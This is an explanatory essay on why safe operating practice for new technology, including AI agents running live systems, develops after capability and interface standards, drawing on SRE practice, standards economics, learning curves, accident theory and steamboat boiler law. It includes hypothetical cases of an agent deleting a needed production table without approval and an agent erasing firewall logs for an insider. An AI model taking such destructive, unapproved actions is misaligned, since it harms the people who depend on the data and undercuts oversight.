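# How safe operating practice develops after a new technology arrives

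## What it takes to run a new technology safely

Operating practice is what competent operators of a technology do to keep it running without serious harm. It covers their procedures, checks and training, the limits they keep to, and how they respond when something breaks. *Capability* is what a technology can do when it works, whether or not anyone knows how to run it safely. Capability almost has to come first, because nobody can practise running a machine that does not exist yet.

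Interface protocols and safety standards each arrive on their own schedule. An *interface protocol* is an agreed format that lets separately built systems connect and exchange requests. A *safety standard* is a written rule on how people must build, test or run a system to limit harm. A finished protocol or published standard does not necessarily mean that people know how to run the technology.

That mistake could have serious consequences with AI agents. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no step-by-step instruction. It is usually built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the other components as tools, outside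 data sources, memory and planning routines. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, judge that safety is harder for agents because their output can be an action with side effects, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do about it.

### One fault on one database

Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a database, and at two in the morning the database stops accepting orders because its disk is full. An engineer asks an agent to clear the fault. The agent reads the logs, finds the full disk, and sees that the largest thing on it is a table of old orders that nothing has written to for a year. Deleting that table would take one command and free enough space.

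The database is *live infrastructure*, a system that people depend on now, like a cloud network or a power grid. Engineers also call such systems "production" to distinguish them from the copies they keep for testing and development, which can look almost identical from the inside.

Capability is not the problem here. The agent found the cause and can write a valid command. The interface protocol does its job too: it fixes how the agent names the tool it wants, how it passes the command along, and how a result or an error message comes back. Everything so far could work perfectly and these questions would still be open:

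- Is this the production copy? An address is enough to deliver a command, but it carries no information about who depends on the machine at the other end.
- Who must approve the deletion? Perhaps nobody for temporary files, and the database's owner for a table of orders.
- Does a backup exist somewhere else? A backup on the same disk, or one that the same login can delete, gives little protection.
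- When should the agent stop? If the deletion fails, or the alarm keeps sounding afterwards, the agent could try something more drastic, or it could wake someone up.
- Who needs to know? The finance team may read the old orders once a quarter, which would explain why the table looks abandoned.

The border between interface and practice is blurred in places, because designers can build some of the answers into the interface. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on how Google runs its services with AI, requires every system that agents touch to offer a "dry run", which predicts the effect of a command without changing anything. But someone had to learn that operators need a rehearsal before anyone could build one into the interface. Google's agents reach their tools through an open protocol, while a separate gateway handles safety checks, confirming that a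 proposed action relates to an open incident and does not collide with another action already under way. In the shop's case, a dry run could show how many rows the command would delete, but not that the finance team needs them.

A safety standard might help with some of this. It could require a second person to approve any deletion on a production system, and a recent test showing that the backup restores. Such rules are useful because they apply across many companies, but for the same reason they cannot cover what one particular database table is for. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note "the immaturity of relevant standards" for agents, and add that governance designed for people does not always carry over to them. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which probably excludes deleting a shop's order history.

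Running a new technology safely also takes operating practice. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) describes operations work as taking control actions to keep a system in a healthy state. On that view, the available commands are only a small part of what an operator needs to know. The operator also has to know what a healthy state looks like for the particular system and which actions would move the system away from it.

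Much of this knowledge is hard to write down. Malik (2026), in *From Reactive to Autonomous*, an account of network operations at Microsoft's Azure cloud, gives three reasons. Experienced engineers often cannot explain how they reach a diagnosis. The right action depends on the time of day, the current load and recent changes, which hardly anyone documents. The infrastructure also changes faster than its documentation. Malik proposes recording what engineers do during real faults instead of asking them to explain their reasoning. If that is right, much of operating practice cannot be written in advance and has to come from running the technology.

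### Words for limiting the damage

Engineers have a small vocabulary for this work, and most of it predates agents.

A *runbook* (or playbook) is a written procedure for handling a known kind of fault, so it helps only with faults that somebody has met or imagined. The steps in the shop's runbook for a full disk might be to confirm which server is affected, clear temporary files, enlarge the disk if that is not enough, and phone the database's owner before touching any table. Large operators accumulate many runbooks. Malik counts 847 at Azure's networking group, about 60% of them partly automated, for a network that produced some 3,000 incidents a day.

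*Rollback* means returning a system to its state before a change. For a faulty software release, this can be as simple as reinstalling the previous version. Reinstalling a program would not bring back the deleted table, so the shop would need its backup and would lose whatever had changed since that backup was made. Rollback can also get harder as agents write more of the code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when dozens of changes go live in quick succession, returning to the last good version may remove security patches that arrived in between.

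An action's *blast radius* is how much damage it would do if it went wrong. Clearing temporary files has a small blast radius. Deleting the table of old orders has a larger one, and wiping both the database and its backups could end the business. The Google white paper warns that an agent's mistake can have a far larger blast radius than a person's, and that the damage can spread faster, because agents work at such speed and scale.

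*Least privilege* is the rule that each person or program should have only the access its task requires. An agent that handles full disks needs to read logs and enlarge disks, but arguably doesn't need a login that can delete database tables. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the rule with an invented case. A company gives an agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both without malfunctioning, because its permissions allow it.

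### How engineers ran these systems before agents

The best-documented operating practice for live software is site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's name for having software engineers run its services. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book on SRE, dates the practice to 2003, when its founder joined the company and took over a production team of seven.

The approach starts by accepting some failure. A service with an availability target of 99.99% has an "error budget" of 0.01%, which its engineers may use for the risk of new features. Over a 90-day quarter (129,600 minutes), that allows about 13 minutes of downtime. Google's *Being On-Call* uses calculations like this to plan how its staff work. Engineers take turns being on call, typically with five minutes to respond for a service that users see directly and thirty for less urgent systems. If the shop had the same target,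 someone would be at a keyboard by 2:05 to answer its 2:00 alarm, and an outage that began with the alarm would use up the quarter's allowance by 2:13.

The on-call engineer has clear rules on whom to call next and playbooks to follow. Google credits the playbooks with making repairs roughly three times faster than improvising. That figure is Google's summary of its own experience, and the chapter doesn't explain how it was measured, so it is safer to trust the direction of the effect than its size. Google also limits the workload. An average incident takes six hours, including finding the cause, repairing the damage, writing the review and fixing the underlying bugs, so a twelve-hour shift should have no more than two. With more than that, engineers have no time to learn from what happened.

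Changes to live systems are the main cause of outages, accounting for roughly 70% of them according to Google (again its own figure). The standard response is gradual release, in which engineers give the new version to a small share of users, compare it with the old version, and roll it back if it does worse. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a defect makes 20% of requests fail, but only 5% of traffic goes to the new version, so the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. An error rate that low hardly shows in the service's total, so engineers have to track each version separately. Gradual release is necessary even after testing, because test environments never match production exactly and some defects appear only under real traffic.

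Gradual release works only for changes that engineers can introduce in stages. The shop's engineers can try a new checkout page on one customer in twenty, but a command that deletes a whole table takes effect for everyone at once. Before running a command like that, they need approval and a working backup.

After a failure, engineers write a review called a postmortem. An *incident* is an event in operation that caused harm or could have, and a *near miss* is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. Google asks its staff to start writing as soon as they have resolved an incident and to give a full account of how it unfolded, what went well and what failed. The reviews are blameless, meaning that the writers assume everyone involved meant well and look for faults in the system. Google's *Introduction* rates reviews of incidents that set off no alarm as even more valuable,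 because they probably reveal gaps in monitoring. Over the years, these reviews add to an *operating record*, which counts a system's hours or actions in real use, its failures and its near misses.

The same chapter describes how this learning can go badly. In traditional companies, where one team writes software and another runs it, the operations team may add a check to its launch review for every problem that ever caused an outage. The list grows without limit, and not all of it is useful. Developers respond by having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which avoid the review. People will look for ways around rules that slow them down, even when those rules came from real failures.

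Operating skills also fade without use. Google wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who spend too long away from production discover the gaps in their knowledge only when an incident occurs. Between shifts, teams rehearse past failures in a role-playing exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune.

Google published the first edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* in 2016, thirteen years after that team of seven. The engineers clearly had working methods well before then, so the gap is a better measure of how long outsiders waited for a full account than of how long the methods took to develop. A decade later, the company has completely rewritten the book, in part to cover the effects of AI on production systems.

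### Agents on call, and the evidence about them

By late 2026 agents were doing a good part of this work. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026), from the foundation behind much open-source cloud software, notes that the ordinary coding agents engineers already use can investigate faults in running clusters of machines. In December, Stevens's *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (2026) reported that specialised agents were helping smaller teams find root causes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google's own agent has handled thousands of production incidents, and that for minor ones it makes the repair without waiting for a person's approval.

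Eight kinds of evidence help show whether operating practice has kept up. Theory offers reasons why companies might agree on interfaces before anyone knows how to run the systems they connect. The history of steam boilers provides a complete case, from early explosions to routine inspection. Statistical studies of airlines, rocket launches and surgery measure *learning curves*, the fall in cost or failure rate as experience accumulates. The other five kinds concern agents directly: standards documents, controlled tests on simulated systems, surveys of companies that use agents, incident reports (some involving deleted production databases), and field deployments. Some of those deployments use *staged permission*, which means letting a system do more unsupervised only as its operating record grows, and less after failures.

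Two questions apply to all eight. The first is whether the evidence shows practice lagging behind capability and interfaces, and the second is whether it shows what closes the lag. Evidence can be strong on one question and offer almost nothing on the other. For instance, incident reports may establish that operators lacked a procedure without indicating which procedure would have worked.

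## Why interfaces are agreed before operators know how to run a system

Companies that want their products to work together can agree on an interface in a series of meetings. They have to choose a format, write it down and build to it, and the people at the meetings probably know everything this requires. A meeting about how to run the connected products safely would stall, because nobody has run them yet. Economists, statisticians and sociologists have each explained part of this difference, and some of their explanations are stronger than others.

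### Two firms choosing a format

A product has *network effects* if it is worth more to each user when more people use products that work with it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, write a buyer's willingness to pay as r + v(y), where r is what the product would be worth to that buyer if no one else used it, and y is the number of people the buyer expects on the same network. The value those people add is v(y), which rises with y but more and more slowly. Making two firms' products compatible raises y from one firm's expected customers to both firms' combined, so both products become more valuable even if neither firm improves its own.

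Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, reduce the firms' choice to a game with three quantities. Each firm earns B if both go their own way, and C if they settle on one format, where C is larger than B. The firm whose favourite wins also gets a private bonus D, perhaps because it owns patents on the format or has a head start in building for it. Suppose that B is 4, C is 7 and D is 2, and that firm 1 prefers format X while firm 2 prefers Y. The payoffs, with firm 1's first, are then:

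| | Firm 2 uses X | Firm 2 uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses X | 9, 7 | 4, 4 |
| Firm 1 uses Y | 2, 2 | 7, 9 |

In the bottom-left cell, each firm adopts the other's favourite and earns B − D. The outcomes where both firms adopt X or both adopt Y are stable, because neither firm gains by switching on its own. Firm 2 prefers Y, but if firm 1 has committed to X, firm 2 earns 7 by following and 4 by refusing. If D were 20, following would still be better than refusing forever, but each firm would have good reason to hold out for a while and hope the other gave in.

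Agreement should come faster when firms have little private stake in which format wins. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tested this using records from 1993 to 2003 of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's protocols. He measured commercial interest by the share of a committee's participants who came from the private sector, the "suit-to-beard" ratio. For comparison, he used documents that the same committees published without endorsing them as standards, which went through the same publication process but gave participants much less to disagree about. Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. That share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, adding roughly eight months of deliberation per standard.

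The comparison controls for delays that affect both types of document, but it can't entirely rule out that companies joined the committees whose standards were going to be difficult anyway. It still supports the advice Farrell and Simcoe draw from this research, to start early, before firms have committed to rival designs. Starting then means agreeing on standards before anyone has much experience of running the technology.

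The theory supports only the fairly narrow prediction that a few firms will settle an interface quickly if they all expect to gain from it and none has a large network to protect. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society overall. Two compatible firms end up the same size, so the larger one loses market share. If compatibility requires a joint standard, the larger firm can refuse to sign. Farrell and Klemperer, reviewing the field in *Coordination and Lock-in* (2007), conclude that firms probably seek incompatibility too often. Standards written very early also tend to depend on universities and government laboratories, because companies see no money in them yet.

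Committees that cannot agree on everything can also publish an incomplete standard. Farrell and Simcoe describe standards with "vendor specific options", and frameworks that fix only the parts of an interface on which compromise was possible. Committees seem likely to leave out questions about approval, logging or undoing a change, since companies handle these differently and two products can exchange messages without a common rule for them.

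### Who pays for the accidents

Neither model includes accidents, but they are easy to add. Suppose each firm's connected product will later cause harm with an expected cost of 5, of which the firm bears 1 and its customers and strangers bear 4. Suppose also that the firm could prevent the harm by spending 2 on working out procedures.

The firms still benefit from agreeing on format X. They gain 5 and 3 compared with going their own way, and each expects to lose only 1 to accidents. But neither firm benefits from working out the procedures, because it would give up 2 to avoid losing 1, even though everyone together would avoid losing 5. The incentive to work out procedures is weaker still because the interface brings its benefit this year, while the accident may be several years off, perhaps under a different manager.

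The security engineer Anderson made much the same argument about software in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In markets with strong network effects, the first successful product can take most of the customers, so arriving early matters a great deal. Anderson summarises the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considers it perfectly rational. A platform also needs outside developers, and compulsory security controls make their work harder, so vendors make development easy and leave users to keep the result secure.

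Anderson compares how countries handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, but used the money more effectively.

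Four countries are a small sample, and their banks surely differed in other ways. Fraud is also frequent, so a bank that is liable for it pays soon and often, while a company that is liable for a rare disaster may pay nothing for ten years. The comparison is therefore better evidence that liability changes behaviour than that liability would produce good practice against rare accidents.

Some harm falls on people with no connection to the company. According to *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution in 2000, because someone who connects one to the internet does not pay the full cost of doing so. They suggested tradable "vulnerability credits", modelled on carbon credits.

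This argument about incentives explains less than it first appears to. Many organisations write safety rules. Farrell and Simcoe report that compatibility standards made up about 43% of the American National Standards in a 2006 catalogue, and that much of the rest concerned safety and the measurement of performance, though the catalogue doesn't show how long after each technology arrived the rules were written. Some operators also bear most of their own losses. The online shop with the full disk would suffer badly from losing its order history, so it has a strong reason to run its agent carefully, but it may not know how.

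### What people learn only by running things

The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) that technical progress comes from experience, and that people learn how to produce things by producing them. His colleagues treated progress as something that simply happened with time. Arrow wrote that projecting a trend into the future is "basically a confession of ignorance".

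One of his main examples came from aircraft factories. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright had found that each successive airframe of a given type took fewer hours of labour than the one before, following a very regular curve. Another example, which *Learning by Doing* (2011) also mentions, was a Swedish ironworks at Horndal. The works had no significant new investment for fifteen years, yet its output per hour of labour rose by about 2% a year.

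Curves like these are weaker evidence for learning than they look. Lower costs lead to lower prices and more sales, so falling costs may partly cause the growth in production rather than result from it. Bigger production runs also cost less per unit for reasons unrelated to skill, and companies buy better tools while they are gaining experience. The Horndal case largely rules out new equipment as the explanation, but it covers only one factory.

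In *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Geanakoplos points out a tension in Arrow's account. Arrow concluded from the psychology of his day that people learn by solving new problems and that repetition teaches them little, but the learning curve seems to suggest that building more of the same thing is enough to learn. The difference matters a lot for operators, because an agent that has cleared temporary files ten thousand times has given its owners very little experience of what happens when a deletion goes wrong.

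Arrow was writing about the people who make a product. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, in *Inside the Black Box* (1982), added *learning by using*, which is what people discover only after a product has been in service for a long time. In aircraft, his main case, designers could not fully predict how metal would fatigue or engine parts would wear, so airlines began by overhauling engines frequently and lengthened the intervals as they saw how long parts lasted. Some of this knowledge leads to a better design, and the rest leads to better ways to run the existing one, which is operating practice in the sense used here.

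Part of this knowledge is hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard statement of the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a familiar face among thousands but can't say how. Malik's engineers at Azure, who can diagnose a network fault but not explain the diagnosis, seem to be in the same position.

The finance team's need for the old orders is not tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Anyone on the team could state it in a sentence, but nobody has asked. Much of the knowledge operators lack is probably like this, and a careful engineer could find some of it before the system goes live by listing what depends on each table. But the engineer has to know what to ask about, and most of those questions come from past accidents.

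Early agreement on interfaces may speed up the development of operating practice, even though the practice still comes later. If many companies use the same interface, mechanics or engineers can carry what they learn from one company to another. Katz and Shapiro include after-sales service among their sources of network effects. They give the example of foreign carmakers, which at first sold fewer cars because buyers knew that their repair networks were thin and inexperienced.

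### From a mistake to a better procedure

Experience improves practice only if people detect an event, record it, explain it, change a procedure because of it, share the change with others who run similar systems, and check that the change works.

Suppose the shop's agent deletes the old orders at ten past two. The disk has space again, the alarm stops, and every instrument shows a successful repair. *Detection* happens ten weeks later, when someone in finance opens a report and finds it empty. If the finance team had stopped using the report that year, nobody would have learned anything, although the agent's decision would have been just as bad.

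An engineer then restores the table from a backup, which takes twenty minutes, and is likely to close the ticket without recording what happened. Even if there is a record, its explanation may stop too early. "The agent deleted the wrong table" is true but not useful, because it leaves out the cause. A better explanation would be that the agent took "no recent writes" to mean "no longer needed", and that the database had no field naming the table's owner.

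How the engineers change the procedure depends on which explanation they accept. They might forbid agents to delete anything, but then every full disk will wake someone up. Or they might require the owner's approval, which works only if the list of owners is up to date.

A famous failure to spread a safety lesson comes from nuclear power. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer understood what had happened and urged the company to send its customers new instructions. The company still had not done so by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted.

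Lessons can also fail to spread because there are too many of them. Anderson imagines a well-funded tester who reports so many software bugs that the manufacturer starts to filter out the messages.

Small losses at each stage compound. If each of the six stages after the event works 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 26% of events (0.8⁶) get through all six. At 90%, the figure is 53%. These percentages are invented, but they show why an operator can have a lot of experience and still develop little operating practice from it.

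The remaining step is to check whether a new rule works. If the shop adopts one and nothing goes wrong for a month, the rule may be working, or the fault may be one that occurs only every two years.

### How long a clean record has to be

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much an absence of failures is worth. Let p be the chance that a single change to a live system causes harm. If the changes are independent, the chance of n harmless changes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is good evidence that the harm rate is below p if a system with rate p would be unlikely to produce one. Putting "unlikely" at the conventional 5% gives

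(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

This is the *rule of three*, which also means that after n harmless changes, the harm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n.

To support a claim that fewer than 1 change in 10,000 causes harm, an operator therefore needs about 30,000 changes without harm. At 200 changes a day, that takes 150 days. A single harmful change raises the requirement to about 47,000 changes, or 237 days. Even a system that meets the target can fail to produce a harm-free record. If its true rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the target rate, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 30,000 changes without harm.

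A conformity test for an interface takes minutes. The specification lists the messages that each side must accept and the replies it must give, so a tester can send each message and compare the reply with the document. No one has to depend on the system during the test, and failures show up at once. The tests miss some faults, particularly with unusual combinations of messages, but two firms can reasonably expect to know within a week of meeting whether their products connect.

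The 150 days is also an optimistic figure, because it relies on three assumptions that live systems often break.

The changes have to be independent. If an agent applies one faulty template to 500 servers, the operator has learned about one decision, not 500. The number of changes also overstates the evidence when the changes are of very different kinds. If only 30 of 30,000 harmless changes were deletions, the record is still compatible with a harm rate of nearly 10% for deletions.

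The system has to stay the same during the count, because a new version of the underlying model, a new tool or a reorganised database could each alter p. Strictly, any such change should restart the count. Few operators would fully accept that rule, and it would be too harsh after a trivial update. But software that changes every month may never accumulate 150 days of evidence about any one version.

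The limit of 1 in 10,000 assumes that someone notices every failure. If operators notice only half the harmful changes, 30,000 apparently clean changes support a limit of only 1 in 5,000. Late discovery also weakens the limit. If harm can take 90 days to appear, as it might with a report that finance reads once a quarter, then by day 150 only the changes from the first 60 days have had time to show their effects. That leaves 12,000 changes, which support a limit of 1 in 4,000.

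Ten companies running the same agent could collect evidence faster by pooling their records, reaching 30,000 changes in 15 days if their systems were similar enough. A simulation could run that many changes overnight, but it would measure the harm rate in the simulator rather than in real systems. Some operators use such counts to decide how much an agent may do alone.

Anderson describes a further difficulty, which arises when a system has a very large number of rare faults. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which shows itself on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find thousands, but probably not the attacker's. (Anderson puts the defender's total at 100,000 bugs and the chance of having found the attacker's at 10%. His own inputs give 10,000 and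 1%, which only strengthens the point.)

The same arithmetic applies without an attacker. If all faults were equally rare, 99% of the possible ones would still be unseen after 10 million hours of operation, so the next failure would almost certainly be new, and no runbook would cover it. Some real faults are more common than others, which helps because operators find and fix those early, but progress slows after that.

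The usual formula for progress that slows down in this way is the power-law learning curve:

f(n) = f(1) × n⁻ᵇ

Here f(n) is the cost or failure rate on the nth attempt, and b determines how fast it falls. For Wright's airframes, b was 1/3, so each doubling of output cut the labour per airframe by about 21%. The eighth airframe took half as many hours as the first, and the thousandth took a tenth as many. Researchers have fitted similar curves to complications in surgery.

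If the rate of harmful changes made by an agent followed Wright's curve, starting at 1 in 100, it would take a million changes to fall to 1 in 10,000. At 200 changes a day, that would take almost fourteen years and include about 150 harmful changes. There is no reason to expect harm to fall at the same rate as the labour hours needed to build an aircraft, and a company that investigates each failure well could do far better. The example mainly shows how much time and harm it takes to learn from failures alone when each one teaches a little less than the one before.

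### Whether experience is enough

So far the argument has been that good practice takes time. Some scholars, for two quite different reasons, doubt that time will fix the problem.

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new, people could change it easily but do not yet know which changes it needs. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which decided that the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

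The economics of compatibility gives a reason for the second half of the dilemma. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, show that when users must move gradually to a new standard, the first to move bear a disproportionate share of the burden of incompatibility. Each user would prefer to wait, so a whole industry can stay with a standard it would be better off leaving. If operators learned from experience that every agent protocol should carry the name of the data's owner, the first company to insist on it might find that most of its tools stopped working.

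To manage his dilemma, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct, and keeping alternatives open for as long as possible. Software does fairly well by that test. For example, engineers can add checks to Google's separate gateway for reviewing its agents' actions without changing the protocol that carries the commands. But it's much harder for a company to stop relying on agents once it has let go of the people who used to do the work.

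The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are *interactively complex*, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor immediately understand. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack and few chances to step in. Small failures that would be harmless separately then combine before anyone can work out what is happening.

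Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading case. A light on the control panel went out when the controls sent the relief valve a signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open.

Perrow argued that complex systems need decentralised control, so that the people nearest to a strange fault are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central control and drilled responses because there is no time to improvise. An organisation cannot fully do both, so there is no good way to run a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow concluded that society should give up a few technologies, including nuclear power.

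A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous and complicated technology for years with very few serious accidents. From the mid-1980s the group spent long periods with the crews of US aircraft carriers, with air traffic controllers and at a nuclear power plant. It reported that these *high-reliability organisations* trained constantly, had people check each other's work and treated small errors as warnings. On a carrier's flight deck, the crew followed the chain of command in ordinary operations, but when things became hectic, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank.

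That observation directly answers Perrow's organisational argument. Karl Weick, a psychologist who worked with Roberts, argued in 1987 that a strong shared culture lets an organisation be centralised and decentralised at once. If everyone has absorbed the same priorities, a junior member can act alone and still do what its leaders would have wanted. Weick and his co-authors later described a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended him for reporting the loss.

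Perrow and his allies replied that the Berkeley group had chosen organisations because they were successful, so it could not tell whether less successful ones did the same things. They also questioned whether the cases were hard enough, since air traffic control, for instance, has more slack and fewer hidden interactions than a reactor. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never produced an accidental nuclear detonation and so seemed very reliable. He found a long series of alarming near misses. Military organisations had often hidden or explained away their errors, and so learned less from them than the Berkeley researchers would have expected. Sagan judged that the evidence favoured Perrow.

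The defenders of high reliability also have a strong reply, which is that Perrow's theory is very hard to refute. An accident in a complex, tightly coupled system confirms it, while a long period without one shows only that the accident has not happened yet. La Porte also protested that his group had never claimed that organisations could eliminate accidents, only that some did much better than anyone had reason to expect. On Perrow's own account, most accidents are not "normal" ones but come from an ordinary failure of a part or a procedure, and experience helps most with those failures.

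The high-reliability studies are less reassuring for operators of a new technology than for operators of an old one. The US Navy had been flying aircraft from carriers for about sixty years when the Berkeley group came aboard. Crews practised the same operations many times a day, with equipment that changed slowly and budgets that few companies could match. The researchers observed mature practice, which is valuable, but they arrived much too late to see how the Navy developed it or how many pilots died in the process.

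In principle, a long enough operating record could settle part of the dispute. If experience is enough, the rate of serious accidents should keep falling along something like the power-law curve. If Perrow is right about a particular system, the rate should follow c + a × n⁻ᵇ and level off at c, where a sets the initial rate of accidents that people can learn to prevent and c is the rate of those that practice cannot prevent. To distinguish the two curves, the record would have to continue until most of the preventable accidents had stopped, with accidents counted the same way throughout and little change in the technology. Very few technologies have left such a record.

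## The historical record of steam boilers

Engineers in the United States and Britain were building high-pressure steam engines soon after 1800, and Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat to 1816. Congress did not pass a strong safety law until 1852. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compiles yearly figures on explosions, deaths and travel on the Mississippi and its tributaries (the "western rivers") from 1825 to 1860. These figures can be used to check separately whether rules came late and whether safe practice was slow to develop.

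### Why boilers burst at the dock

A typical western boiler was an iron cylinder 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Two wide tubes called flues carried hot gas from the fire through the cylinder, boiling the water around them. A large boat had up to seven of these boilers side by side, often directly beneath the passengers.

A boiler bursts when the steam pressure is too high or the iron is too weak to hold it. River engineers sometimes raised the pressure too far on purpose, by holding the safety valve shut to get more power against a current or a rival boat. Bad iron and clumsy repairs contributed to weak boilers. But *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that most scientists and practical engineers of the time thought the main danger was low water.

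Iron in contact with water stays close to the water's temperature, even with a fire on the other side. If the water drops below the top of a flue, the exposed iron can become red hot, soften and give way at a pressure it would normally hold. On a steamboat, the water usually covered the flues by only an inch, compared with about 14 inches on a locomotive.

The great majority of steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near docks. Langlois and colleagues explain that the pump feeding water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires going to save time at departure, and the water boiled away without being replaced.

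The solution to low water was the "doctor pump", which had its own small engine and could refill the boilers while the boat stood still. Many boats adopted it in the years just before 1852. Rivermen had long known that explosions tended to follow low water, though they could not explain why. This was learning by using, since the boiler and the earlier pump each worked as designed and the danger came from how crews ran them together.

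### Two laws

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and the U.S. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. The inspector had to certify whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the act gave no way of deciding this. Langlois and colleagues describe many inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn very little by looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure.

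The act also required the master to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. That kept the pressure down, but the boiler lost water as steam while the feed pump was idle, so the rule may have made the low-water problem worse. In an 1843 amendment, the U.S. Congress was still asking its examiners how best to test a boiler and what pressure limit to set.

The law that the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852 was much more specific:

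| | 1838 law | 1852 law |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler inspection | Every six months, with no stated test | Every year, with a water-pressure test at 1.5 times working pressure |
| Pressure limit | None | 110 pounds per square inch for a new standard boiler; others in proportion to their strength |
| Safety valves | Crew must open one at stops | Inspectors may put one beyond the crew's control |
| Feed water | No rule | Ample supply at all times, moving or stopped |
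| Engineers | "Experienced and skilful", with no licence | One-year licence, which inspectors can revoke |
| Who pays the inspector | The owner, $5 a visit | The government |

For the pressure test, inspectors filled the boiler with water and pumped more in. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits during the test instead of exploding. A boiler that held 165 pounds per square inch could then work at up to 110.

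The 1852 law also helped spread lessons. Licensed engineers had to tell inspectors about defects and dangerous accidents or lose their licences, and nine supervising inspectors met at least once a year to agree on rules.

Some of these rules were proposed 35 years before they became compulsory. In 1817 a panel advising Philadelphia's city council recommended pressure tests and a second, locked safety valve, but the state legislature ignored the advice. In the mid-1840s a bill before the U.S. Congress proposed that an inspector chosen from among working engineers should test every boiler with water pressure. The delay was largely political, because many legislators believed that owners' self-interest would protect passengers and were reluctant to interfere with private property.

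The feed-water rule, by contrast, mostly required laggards to do what careful operators had started doing. Boats were already adopting doctor pumps when Congress required a water supply that worked "whether such vessel is in motion or not".

### Explosions before and after the laws

Langlois and colleagues measured risk as explosions per million person-miles, where a person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile. The rate fell from 0.080 in 1825 to 0.008 in 1852 and 0.002 in 1860. The risk per mile had therefore fallen by about 90% before the stronger law took effect on the western rivers in January 1853.

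People living beside the rivers could easily have thought the opposite. Travel grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, so explosions rose from 4 a year to 16 even though each mile became safer. (Multiplying the authors' rates by their mileage gives these counts.)

The historian John Burke gave the standard account in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). As Langlois and colleagues summarise it, relying on owners' self-interest failed, and public anger and scientific advice eventually pushed a reluctant government to regulate. They agree with Burke that the 1852 law reduced explosions, but deny that the system before it was out of control.

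To separate the law from the trend, they fitted an equation to the 36 yearly rates:

ln(rate) = −18.857 − 0.176 × time + 1.747 × ln(age) + 4.129 × ln(load) − 1.049 × law

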